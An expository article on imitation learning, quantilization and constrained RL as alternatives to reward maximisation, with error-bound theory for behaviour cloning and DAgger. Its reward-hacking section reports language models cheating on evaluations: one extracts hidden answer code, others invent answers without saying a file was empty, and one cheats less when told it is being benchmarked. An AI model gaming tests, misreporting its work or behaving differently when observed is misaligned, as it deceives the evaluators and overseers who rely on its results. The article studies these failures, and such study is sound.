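# Imitation learning, quantilizers and constrained reinforcement learning as alternatives to reward maximisation

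## Reward, proxies and why maximising can go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and gradually comes to favour actions that bring more reward. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chat assistants and coding agents. A programmer may write the reward as a formula, or a second model may learn it from people's judgments of good and bad behaviour. In both cases, the reward usually leaves out something its designers care about, so a program that maximises it can score very well while doing the job badly.

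Imitation learning, quantilization and constrained reinforcement learning are ways of seeking less than the maximum reward. They share a vocabulary and respond to the same fault in maximising.

### The decision problem

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a distribution over starting states, a reward $R(s,a)$, and a transition rule $p(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

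A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives, for each situation, a probability for each action. A driving policy might brake at a yellow light with probability 0.9 and carry on with probability 0.1. The horizon, $H$, is the number of steps in one episode, and the return of a policy is the total reward it collects in an episode, on average:

$$J(\pi,R)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

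Some authors prefer endless episodes and multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1, to keep the sum finite. The same ideas apply in that setting.

It often helps to forget the order of events and ask only how often things happen. The occupancy measure does that. It records how often, on average, a policy visits each pair of state and action:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Pr{}_{\!\pi}(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

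The return is then $H$ times the average reward under $\mu_\pi$. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under any reward of this form, including one that nobody has written down. However, two policies can agree in almost every state and still have very different occupancy measures. For example, if two drivers make the same choice at every junction except one early in the day, they spend the rest of the day on different roads.

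### True reward, proxy reward and base policy

The true reward, $R$, is what the designers want, including what they did not write down. The proxy reward, $\tilde R$, is the one they wrote or learned. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) writes the true reward as the sum of an explicit reward, which the program receives, and an implicit reward, which it does not. Where the implicit reward is negative, it represents harm that the proxy leaves out. Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means scoring high on the proxy reward while doing badly on the true one.

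Proxies are usually reasonable when people behave as they ordinarily do. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) discusses a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow among human drivers. The designers want short commutes, and they might reward average speed, because faster traffic goes with shorter commutes when people drive normally. A base policy represents this kind of ordinary behaviour explicitly, as the trusted or familiar distribution of behaviour from which a method departs only to a limited degree. (For a single choice, it is called the base distribution.) The paper defines reward hacking as the case where optimising a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the base policy leads to less true reward than the base policy earns.

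### A trading assistant with four plans

Suppose a firm builds an assistant that picks one trading plan each morning. The base distribution is how often the firm's trusted traders would choose each plan. The proxy reward is profit. The hidden cost covers everything profit omits, such as fines and the losses of other investors.

| Plan | Base probability | Proxy profit | Hidden cost | True value |
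|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Aggressive | 0.199 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Market manipulation | 0.001 | 10 | 100 | −90 |

There is one state and one step, so a policy here is nothing more than four probabilities, and they are also its occupancy measure.

A maximiser takes the plan with the highest proxy profit. That is manipulation, with a profit of 10 and a true value of −90. An assistant that copies the base distribution gets

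$$0.5\times1+0.3\times2+0.199\times4+0.001\times(-90)=1.806.$$

Copying the traders earns an average profit of 1.906, less a hidden cost of 0.1 because they manipulate the market one day in a thousand. The best plan is the aggressive one, worth 4, so copying earns less than half of what an assistant with the true reward would earn. It still does far better than the maximiser, which fails because the proxy is wrong about a plan that the trusted traders almost never choose. The proxy is exactly right about the other three plans.

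How far has an assistant moved from the traders? The standard measure is the KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the probabilities of two policies, taken over what the first one does:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

With natural logarithms, divergence from the base distribution is measured in nats. It is $\ln(1/0.199)\approx1.6$ nats for a policy that always chooses the aggressive plan and $\ln(1/0.001)\approx6.9$ nats for one that always chooses manipulation. Copying the base distribution exactly gives zero divergence. The divergence is infinite if a policy takes an action the base policy never takes.

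### Why more search finds more errors

The maximiser in the table compares all four plans at once. Real systems search for plans, and what they choose depends on how much they search. If the assistant draws $n$ plans from the base distribution and keeps the most profitable one, it chooses manipulation whenever manipulation is among the plans drawn, which happens with probability $1-0.999^n$.

| Plans drawn | Chance that manipulation wins | Average true value |
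|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.81 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.85 |
| 100 | 9.5% | −4.95 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −55.4 |

A little selection helps, because it mostly replaces cautious plans with aggressive ones. With too much selection, the outcome is disastrous, even though average profit keeps rising as things get worse. The procedure doesn't aim at the flaw, and Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an optimiser needs no representation of the evaluator's weakness, because keeping the high scorers is enough to make a rare error common.

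The same thing happens in a milder form even when no single score is badly off. Imagine 100 plans of equal true value, each with a score equal to that value plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average out to zero across all the plans, but the top scorer's error averages about 2.5, or about 3.2 if there are 1,000 plans. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Taller players do tend to be better, but the team will be disappointed if it expects that trend to hold as strongly among the players it picked.

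Discounting suspiciously high scores can correct this for ordinary noise, at least in principle. A Bayesian estimate pulls each score back towards what is typical, which removes the predictable disappointment. Demski and Garrabrant are less hopeful about what they call the extremal case, where optimisation pushes into a region in which the proxy no longer tracks the goal at all. Manipulation is such a case. The discount is only as good as the prior beliefs behind it, and the search selects plans that look good under those beliefs. There may also be no warning, because weak optimisation never reaches the region where the proxy fails.

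An imperfect score is not always dangerous. If 5 is added to every profit in the table, the score is wrong about every plan, but the ranking stays the same and so does the maximiser's choice. Wahi makes the general point that what matters is whether the errors affect the behaviour the optimiser favours. Distance from the base policy is an imperfect guide to that, because an exploit can be close to ordinary behaviour and the score can still be accurate far from it.

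Writing a better reward does little to solve the problem. A reward for a self-driving car would have to weigh arrival time, comfort, traffic law and much else that is hard to measure. Laidlaw and colleagues also cite a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that a proxy is "unhackable" only if it equals the true reward up to scale, in which case no proxy is needed.

### Reward hacking in practice

The best-known early case comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described a program that had learned to play it with the game's score as its reward. The program travelled in a small circle, hitting the same bonus over and over, because this scored more than finishing the race. The case has the same elements as the trading table: a sensible proxy, a rare behaviour that no ordinary player would bother with, and an optimiser that found it.

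Language models now cheat on tests in ways that make their abilities harder to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally summarises such tests as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. For this model, the estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how the cheating is scored.

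| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

Telling a model not to cheat has helped less than one might expect. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints results from a 2025 METR test of several wordings of the instructions for a programming task. The model hacked in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat, 70% when asked not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. All the figures are multiples of five, which suggests few runs per wording, so the 95% may well be noise, but no wording brought the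 rate much below 70%, which is harder to dismiss.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) has the most direct evidence on whether the training causes the behaviour. The researchers built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something unintended. In one, the model must complete a batch of tasks, but the file that describes one task is empty, and the grading code checks little more than the format of the answers. A model games the specification if it invents an answer and does not mention that the file was empty. The researchers compared four pairs of open-weight models, each pair consisting of a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. Averaged over the models, it rose by 301% in the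 coding settings and by 43% in the others.

Part of that rise in gaming may be due to greater skill. The earlier models struggled to make any progress in the more complicated settings, and a model has to make some progress in a setting before it can cheat there. But the simpler settings take little skill to exploit, and gaming also rose outside coding, even though much of the training consisted of mathematics and coding problems.

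It is unsettled whether more capable models hack more often, and Rogero lists studies that point in both directions. The latest figures are from peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, which used a benchmark still under construction. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest. In one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, peralice added a line to the prompt identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the rate dropped from 34% to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). This was a couple of days' work and peralice calls it tentative, but if it holds up, a low cheating rate on a test is weaker evidence than it used to be about what a model does elsewhere.

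### Three places to intervene

The trading assistant goes wrong because it has a flawed target, selects for that target as hard as it can, and can choose any plan. Imitation learning changes the target, so the assistant tries to match what a demonstrator does and ignores the proxy reward. Quantilization keeps the proxy but limits how hard the assistant selects for it, by picking at random from the better-scoring part of the base distribution. Constrained reinforcement learning still maximises the proxy but allows only policies whose expected costs, specified separately from the reward, stay within a budget.

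## Behaviour cloning and how its errors build up

Behaviour cloning is the simplest kind of imitation learning. The learner uses supervised learning on recordings of a demonstrator to predict what the demonstrator did in each state. If the copy is close enough, it should also avoid the hidden harms that the demonstrator avoids. How close it has to be depends on how errors add up over an episode, and the theory of how they add up has changed a good deal since 2010.

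### The procedure

Engineers first record $n$ episodes of the demonstrator's behaviour as lists of states and actions. A learning algorithm then searches a policy class $\Pi$, such as all the settings of a neural network's weights, for the policy that best predicts the recorded actions. Finally, the engineers run that policy, which acts in whatever states it reaches.

Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, traces the approach to Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, a self-driving system of the late 1980s. Pomerleau drove a vehicle while a computer recorded coarse camera images and the steering angle for each. He then trained a small neural network to produce the angle from the image.

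"Best" needs a measure of error. The indicator loss counts the steps at which the policy's action differs from the recorded one. The log loss depends on how much probability the policy gave to the recorded action:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\ln\frac{1}{\pi(a^i_t\mid s^i_t)}$$

Here $i$ numbers the episodes and $t$ the steps. Minimising this sum is the same as choosing the policy under which the recorded episodes are most probable. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that language models learn from text in the same way. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the demonstrators are the people who wrote the text.

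For the trading assistant, minimising log loss gives a clone that chooses each plan as often as it appears in the records. With 1,000 recorded mornings, there is a 37% chance that manipulation never appears, and the clone then never manipulates. There is an 18% chance that it appears exactly twice. The clone then manipulates about twice as often as the traders, and its average true value drops from 1.81 to about 1.71. These errors stay small because each morning starts afresh, whereas in most tasks one action affects the next state.

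### How one mistake leads to others

Bagnell describes a driving game in which a person drives some laps and a linear regression learns from them to map the screen image to a steering angle. The controller soon leaves the road. Neither a weak model nor overfitting explains the failure, because a linear predictor is good enough for this task and its error on held-out images is close to its training error.

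A slightly wrong steering angle puts the car nearer to the edge of the road than the person usually drove, so the next image looks unlike the training images. The next prediction is likely to be worse, and the car drifts further. The clone failed three or four times per lap, and it kept failing however much data it had, because more laps by a good driver add very few pictures of the road's edge.

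Supervised learning normally assumes that test examples come from the same distribution as training examples. But a cloned policy's own actions determine which examples it sees next, so a few early errors can give it a very different occupancy measure from the demonstrator's.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the demonstrator $\pi_E$ is deterministic. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the clone chooses a different action from the demonstrator at step $t$, in the states the demonstrator reaches, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the $H$ steps.

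To derive the bound, run the clone and the demonstrator side by side from the same starting state, with the same luck in the transitions. They stay in the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. From then on, assume the worst: the clone earns nothing and the demonstrator would have earned 1 at each of the $H-t+1$ remaining steps. This gives

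$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon_t\,(H-t+1)\;\le\;H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon_t\;=\;H^2\varepsilon.$$

The loss can grow with $H^2$ because the policy can make a mistake at any of $H$ steps, and each mistake can affect all the steps that remain. Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, found the same quadratic growth for episodes that never end, with $1/(1-\gamma)$ in place of $H$. In their proof, a small difference in action probabilities can grow by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ when it becomes a difference between occupancy measures, and by the same factor again when that becomes a difference in return. With $\gamma=0.99$, each factor is 100.

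Suppose a clone has a 0.1% chance at each step of leaving the track for good. The chance that it has left by step $t$ is $1-0.999^t$, and summing this over the episode gives the average number of steps it spends off the track.

| Steps in the episode | Lost if every slip is final | Lost if a slip costs one step | Bound $H^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
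| 1,000 | 368 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 10 | 100,000 |

Lengthening an episode from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplies the loss by 75 if the agent cannot recover from a mistake, and by 10 if each mistake loses only one step's reward. In much longer episodes, nearly every run leaves the track early, and the bound on the loss exceeds the total reward available.

The third column depends on the clone's error rate in the states it reaches itself, as well as on a forgiving environment. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) considers tasks in which the demonstrator could take over after any mistake with an extra loss of at most $u$. The clone's total loss is then at most $uH\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the clone's error rate in those states. This rate can't be measured from recordings of the demonstrator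 alone, so the paper's interactive method, DAgger, collects the missing data.

Ross and Bagnell gave a task in which a policy with error rate $\varepsilon$ loses about $H^2\varepsilon$. But *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) points out that behaviour cloning solves this task perfectly after a single demonstration. The example shows how much a policy with a given error rate can lose, but leaves open whether a sensible learner would end up with such a policy.

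Rajaraman and colleagues therefore built a harder family of tasks. Every learner has an expected loss of at least order $|S|H^2/n$ on some task in the family, where $|S|$ is the number of states, even if it can question the demonstrator while learning. The learner can only guess in states it never saw during training, and in these tasks a wrong guess adds to the loss for the rest of the episode. The factor of $H^2$ depends on the demonstrator being allowed to follow a different rule at each step, as it is in this family.

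### Counting bad episodes instead of bad steps

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, removed at least one factor of $H$ from the bound for a large class of problems. They count the episodes that contain a disagreement, whereas the older analysis counts the steps at which one occurs. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the clone and the demonstrator disagree anywhere in an episode, and suppose an episode's total reward lies between 0 and $B$. The clone loses no reward in an episode without disagreement and at most $B$ in any other, so its expected loss is at most $B\rho$.

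For example, suppose an episode has 100 steps, each worth up to 1, and a clone disagrees with the expert somewhere in 5% of episodes. It loses at most 5 per episode on average. If it disagrees at only one step in each of those episodes, $\varepsilon$ is 0.05% and the old bound $H^2\varepsilon$ is also 5. If it disagrees at every step of those episodes, $\varepsilon$ is 5% and the old bound is 500, five times the reward available, even though the average loss is still at most 5.

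How small can training make $\rho$? The log loss finds the policy under which whole episodes are most probable, so standard statistical theory limits how far the clone's distribution over whole episodes can be from the demonstrator's. The measure of distance is the squared Hellinger distance, $D_{\mathrm H}^2(P,Q)=\sum(\sqrt P-\sqrt Q)^2$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no overlap. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is at most $2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. (Similar results hold for infinite classes.)

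The rest of the proof connects this distance to the loss. When the demonstrator is deterministic, the probability of a disagreement during the clone's own runs is at most $4D_{\mathrm H}^2$. It is also the same during the demonstrator's runs, because the two stay in the same states until they first disagree. This symmetry lets the proof pass from one set of states to the other without paying a factor of $H$. Altogether,

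$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;8B\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

For example, with a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the loss is at most 1.4% of $B$, whether the episode has 10 steps or 10,000.

The bound requires the demonstrator to be deterministic and the policy class to contain the demonstrator's policy (realizability). The effect of the horizon then depends on how the policy is parameterised and how the reward is scaled. If the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does, $\ln|\Pi|$ need not grow with $H$, but if it has separate parameters for each step, $\ln|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $H$. The factor $B$ is 1 if the total reward is rescaled to at most 1, and $H$ if every step can earn up to 1 (dense rewards).

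| Reward | Shared parameters | Separate parameters at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total at most 1 | No growth with $H$ | Proportional to $H$ |
| Up to 1 at every step | Proportional to $H$ | Proportional to $H^2$ |

Rajaraman and colleagues studied the case in the bottom right cell, so the two results are consistent. Foster and colleagues also proved that no learner can improve on linear growth for dense rewards in general, even with access to the demonstrator during training.

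The log loss is only part of the explanation. If all the policies in the class are deterministic and the clone reproduces every recorded action, the indicator loss gives a guarantee of the same kind. But if the optimiser stops short of a perfect fit, the factor of $H$ returns in the guarantee for the indicator loss but not in the one for the log loss.

Demonstrators who act at random are an exception. Two runs of the same random demonstrator differ, so $\rho$ no longer measures error. Foster and colleagues found that the loss then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ in the worst case, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. With the total reward capped at 1, the loss still does not depend on the horizon. With dense rewards, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $H^2$ even if the policy shares its parameters across steps. It grows only linearly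 if no single action can raise or lower the expected return by more than a fixed amount.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and on the Atari game Beamrider. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the reward so that the demonstrator, a trained neural network made to act deterministically, earned 1 on average. The clone's loss barely changed with the horizon in Walker2d. In Beamrider it fell as the horizon grew, perhaps because a longer episode contains more examples to learn from.

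In a third task, where a small transformer had to close strings of brackets correctly, the loss did rise with length. The researchers attribute this to the demonstrator's network, which became more complex as the strings got longer (they used the size of its weights as a rough measure of complexity). In each task, the clone had the same architecture as the demonstrator, so realizability held by design. The experiments are therefore good tests of the theory, but they don't cover what might go wrong when the demonstrator is a human.

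### Continuous actions

A robot's action is usually a list of real numbers, such as joint torques or target positions. A regression that predicts these numbers is nearly always off by a little, whereas a classifier that chooses between braking and accelerating can be exactly right. The regression therefore disagrees with the demonstrator at almost every step, which makes a bound based on the probability of disagreement useless. A useful bound has to take into account whether small deviations die out or grow.

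Suppose a deviation $d$ from the demonstrator's path follows $d_{t+1}=a\,d_t+e$, where $e$ is a small new error at each step. If $a=0.9$, the deviation never exceeds $10e$. If $a=1.05$, it reaches about $2{,}600e$ after 100 steps and about $8\times10^{11}e$ after 500. Control engineers call a system exponentially stable if disturbances die out at least exponentially fast, as they do when $a=0.9$.

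*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that cloning can be unsafe even when the system is stable, both on its own (open-loop stable) and under the demonstrator's control (closed-loop stable). Even with smooth dynamics and a smooth, deterministic demonstrator, there are tasks in which the clone's error when it acts exceeds the best achievable error on the demonstrator's own states by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon.

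A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let the system be $x_{t+1}=0.9x_t+u_t$, where $u$ is the action. With no action, $x$ shrinks by 10% per step. The demonstrator uses $u=-0.4x$, which halves $x$ at every step. If $x$ is close to zero throughout the demonstrations, the data contain almost no information about the slope $-0.4$. A clone that uses $u=+0.15x$ matches the recorded actions almost perfectly, but under its control $x$ grows by 5% per step.

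In this sketch, a cautious learner could play $u=0$ and be safe. The actual proof rules that out by using two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator, and too little data to tell which system is the real one. Each demonstrator stabilises its own system but not the other. Playing $u=0$ would be stable in both systems but would not match the recorded actions, and any other choice the learner makes does badly on one of the two.

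The result covers any algorithm that learns from the demonstrations alone, including offline reinforcement learning, provided that the policy it produces is smooth, depends only on the current state, and has the same random noise (if any) in every state. If the system can be unstable on its own, Simchowitz and colleagues show that no algorithm of any kind avoids exponential growth in the worst case. They also prove that plain behaviour cloning does well if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the states.

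These are worst cases, and the policies that Foster and colleagues cloned in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, did not get worse over 500 steps. But the worst case is easy to simulate. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on their hard example, the errors of ordinary cloning with a squared-error loss compounded badly. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random draw, did better, and better still when it committed to 4 or 8 actions at a time. In the long run, all of these policies did worse than taking random actions or no action at all. Random actions and inaction led to larger errors at first, but the system's own stability kept those errors from accumulating.

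### Action chunking and noisy demonstrations

In action chunking, the policy observes the state, predicts the next $\ell$ actions, and executes them all before observing the state again. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain why this improves control even though it discards feedback. In their account, the clone's feedback destabilises the system, and the time between observations allows the system's own stability to take effect.

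In the one-dimensional sketch, suppose the faulty clone plans each chunk as if $x$ will halve at every step, as it did for the demonstrator. Its planned actions are then $0.15x$, $0.075x$, $0.0375x$ and so on, which quickly become too small to do harm.

| Actions per chunk | Change in $x$ over one chunk | Size of $x$ after 100 steps, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.05 | 131 |
| 2 | × 1.02 | 2.7 |
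| 4 | × 0.88 | 0.04 |

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues has the same threshold. Once the chunks are long enough, the total squared deviation over an episode is at most a constant times the clone's squared error on the demonstrator's states, and the constant does not depend on the horizon. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the system's stability constants, so fairly short chunks are enough. The theorem requires that the system be stable on its own and that the clone's predicted actions would be stable in the dynamics the clone implicitly assumes.

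Tests on tool_hang, a simulated robot task, are consistent with this. With 100 demonstrations, the success rate rose sharply when the robot executed slightly longer chunks, while the number of actions the model predicted made little lasting difference. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that isn't stable without feedback, chunking made performance far worse.

For systems of that kind, Zhang and colleagues change the data by adding random noise to the demonstrator's action before the system executes it in some recordings. The dataset keeps the action the demonstrator chose. The noise pushes the system off its usual path, so the recordings show how the demonstrator recovers. In the one-dimensional sketch, noise would move $x$ away from zero and reveal the slope $-0.4$.

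With half the episodes noisy and half clean, the squared deviation is at most of order $H/\sigma^2$ times the error on the recorded states, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. This bound grows linearly with $H$ instead of exponentially, and the system no longer has to be stable on its own. The demonstrator must still be able to stabilise it, and the dynamics and policies must be smooth. More noise lowers the bound, as long as $\sigma$ is not too large.

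The clean labels are essential. Zhang and colleagues tested noise on HalfCheetah that shifted each part of the action by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Cloning the noisy actions failed catastrophically, but cloning the clean ones gave better results than cloning demonstrations recorded without noise. A single round of noisy recording did about as well as methods that return to the demonstrator repeatedly. They acknowledge that adding random noise to the actions may be undesirable for some robots, especially in highly dexterous work.

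### When the learner cannot represent the demonstrator

Realizability is the least plausible of the assumptions behind the log-loss result. A robot may lack information that the demonstrator had, and a language model with a limited number of parameters can't reproduce the distribution of all the text on the internet. Rohatgi and colleagues studied what happens then, which statisticians call misspecification. The best policy in the class has some squared Hellinger distance $\varepsilon_{\min}^2$ from the demonstrator, and the question is how much worse the learned policy is:

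$$D_{\mathrm H}^2(\hat\pi,\pi_E)\;\le\;C\,\varepsilon_{\min}^2+\text{an error that vanishes as } n \text{ grows}$$

For the log loss, $C$ can be at least proportional to $H$, however much data there is. It can be infinite if some policy in the class gives zero probability to an action that the demonstrator takes. If no policy in the class makes an action more than $W$ times less likely than the demonstrator does, $C$ is roughly $H\ln W$ for a fixed level of confidence.

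The reason is that the log loss penalises rare failures very heavily. A model that writes 1,000 tokens at a time might be perfect except on one prompt in 10,000, where it gives every correct token a tenth of the probability it should have. Its average excess loss is $0.0001\times1{,}000\times\ln 10\approx0.23$ nats per text. A second model with an excess loss of 0.2 nats on every prompt has a lower average loss, so training selects it, even though the first model is better on all but one prompt in 10,000.

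When the total reward lies between 0 and 1 and there is plenty of data, the lost reward is at most of order $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon_{\min}$. If $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is 0.01, that is about 0.01 for $C=1$ and about 0.3 for $C=1{,}000$.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that the ρ-estimator, an algorithm from the statistics literature, could in principle avoid this problem by keeping $C$ constant whatever the horizon. It compares each policy with every other policy on whole episodes and replaces the logarithm with a bounded function, so rare failures cannot dominate the comparison. But it requires a nested optimisation that is impractical for large models.

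Adjusting the usual objective doesn't help enough, because every method that adds up a separate loss for each token has some task on which $C$ grows at least linearly. The task that proves this has an $\varepsilon_{\min}^2$ of only $2^{-H}$, so the result's practical importance is unclear, but the linear growth for the ordinary log loss doesn't depend on such tiny numbers. An efficient algorithm is also unlikely to make $C$ grow much more slowly than any power of $H$, because doing so even for a simplified class of language models with fixed features would break a standard cryptographic assumption. For a vocabulary of two tokens, an algorithm can reduce $C$ by a constant factor by using more computation.

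### Which case applies to robots and language models

The continuous theory applies to robots, but how badly their errors build up depends on what their actions represent. Many robot arms receive target positions for the hand, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm towards them. Zhang and colleagues point out that this controller stabilises the system the policy acts on, so chunking should work, which may partly explain why chunking is so common in robot learning. A running robot like HalfCheetah has no such stabilising controller, so cloning a policy for it requires recordings that include recovery from disturbances.

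As in the favourable case of Foster and colleagues, language models choose from a finite list of tokens, use the same parameters at every position, and train with the log loss. The exponential result for continuous actions does not apply because tokens are discrete. Unlike in the favourable case, however, human writers are not deterministic, which slows learning, and no model represents them exactly. This misspecification makes the error depend on length again. Rohatgi and colleagues cite a growing body of experiments suggesting that it is also the main cause of the compounding errors that engineers see in practice.

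## Imitation with interaction

A cloned driving policy fails near the edge of the road because its training data contain almost no examples from there. Interactive methods let the unfinished learner drive during training, so that it reaches such states. In one family of methods, the demonstrator then supplies the right actions. In the other, the learner compares its behaviour with the original recordings, without further help from the demonstrator.

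### DAgger

The standard method of the first family is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. It works in rounds:

1. Record some demonstrations and train a first policy on them by behaviour cloning.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the demonstrator label each of those states with the action they would have taken there.
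4. Add the labels to the dataset, train a new policy on all the data so far, and go back to step 2.

In step 2 the learner's own action takes effect even when it is wrong, because the car would never reach the places where the learner needs examples if the demonstrator corrected every error on the spot. In early rounds, the demonstrator can control a random share of the steps, because the first policies make many mistakes and reach states that a better policy never would. At the end, the engineers keep the policy that did best in validation runs.

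Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space. The cloned policy kept driving the kart off the track, as in Bagnell's driving game. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images per round, and the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that could simulate the game exactly. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings never showed Mario standing right next to one, and a cloned Mario often got stuck there. DAgger's policies also got stuck in early rounds, but the planner then labelled those positions and later policies learned to get out.

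### Recoverability

DAgger's guarantee depends on how much one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator then takes over. Let $Q_t(s,a)$ be the expected reward from step $t$ onwards when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the demonstrator makes every later decision. The recoverability constant is

$$u=\max_{t,s,a}\big[Q_t(s,\pi_E(s))-Q_t(s,a)\big].$$

$u$ is small on a wide road, where a good driver can correct a steering mistake within a few steps, but on a cliff road it can be as large as the whole episode's reward.

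To see how $u$ enters the bound, let $\pi^{(t)}$ be the policy that follows the learner for the first $t$ steps and the demonstrator afterwards. Then $\pi^{(0)}$ is the demonstrator and $\pi^{(H)}$ is the learner. The policies $\pi^{(t-1)}$ and $\pi^{(t)}$ differ only in who chooses the action at step $t$, and a wrong choice there costs at most $u$. If $\varepsilon'_t$ is the probability that the learner disagrees with the demonstrator at step $t$, in the states the learner itself reaches, then

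$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big[J(\pi^{(t-1)})-J(\pi^{(t)})\big]\;\le\;u\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon'_t\;=\;uH\varepsilon'.$$

This bound replaces one factor of $H$ in the quadratic bound for cloning with $u$. With 1,000 steps, an error rate of 0.1% and $u=5$, the learner loses at most 5 units of reward. With $u=1{,}000$, the bound is 1,000, which is the whole reward.

The learner still needs a small $\varepsilon'$, and the states that determine $\varepsilon'$ change whenever the policy does. Ross and colleagues therefore treat training as a repeated game. In each round the algorithm chooses a policy, then incurs that policy's loss on the states the policy reaches. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Retraining on all the data so far is no-regret when the loss is strongly convex (curved like a bowl). The policies' average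 loss on their own states is then close to the best loss that any one policy achieves on the pooled data, and at least one of them does no worse than the average. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to $uH$.

The guarantee can fail if the policy class contains no policy that fits the pooled data, as when a simple controller can copy normal driving or recovery from a skid but not both. The guarantee also requires $u$ to be measured in true reward. In the trading example, a morning of manipulation is worth 94 less than a morning with the aggressive plan, whoever trades afterwards, and a small $u$ on the proxy reward does not limit that loss.

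### How much the demonstrator's help is worth

The log-loss analysis of cloning removed much of the theoretical case for DAgger, because it showed that cloning's loss is already of order $H\ln|\Pi|/n$ when each step can earn a reward of up to 1. Foster and colleagues give a bound of order $uH\ln|\Pi|/n$ for DAgger, which is no better unless $u$ is well below 1. The limit they proved for all learners, including interactive ones, holds even in a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, where $u=1$ and the learner knows the transition rule. So without further assumptions about the policy class, interaction can't beat offline cloning with the log loss. If the policy has separate parameters for each step, interaction can do better, because it replaces the factor $H$ in cloning's bound with $u$.

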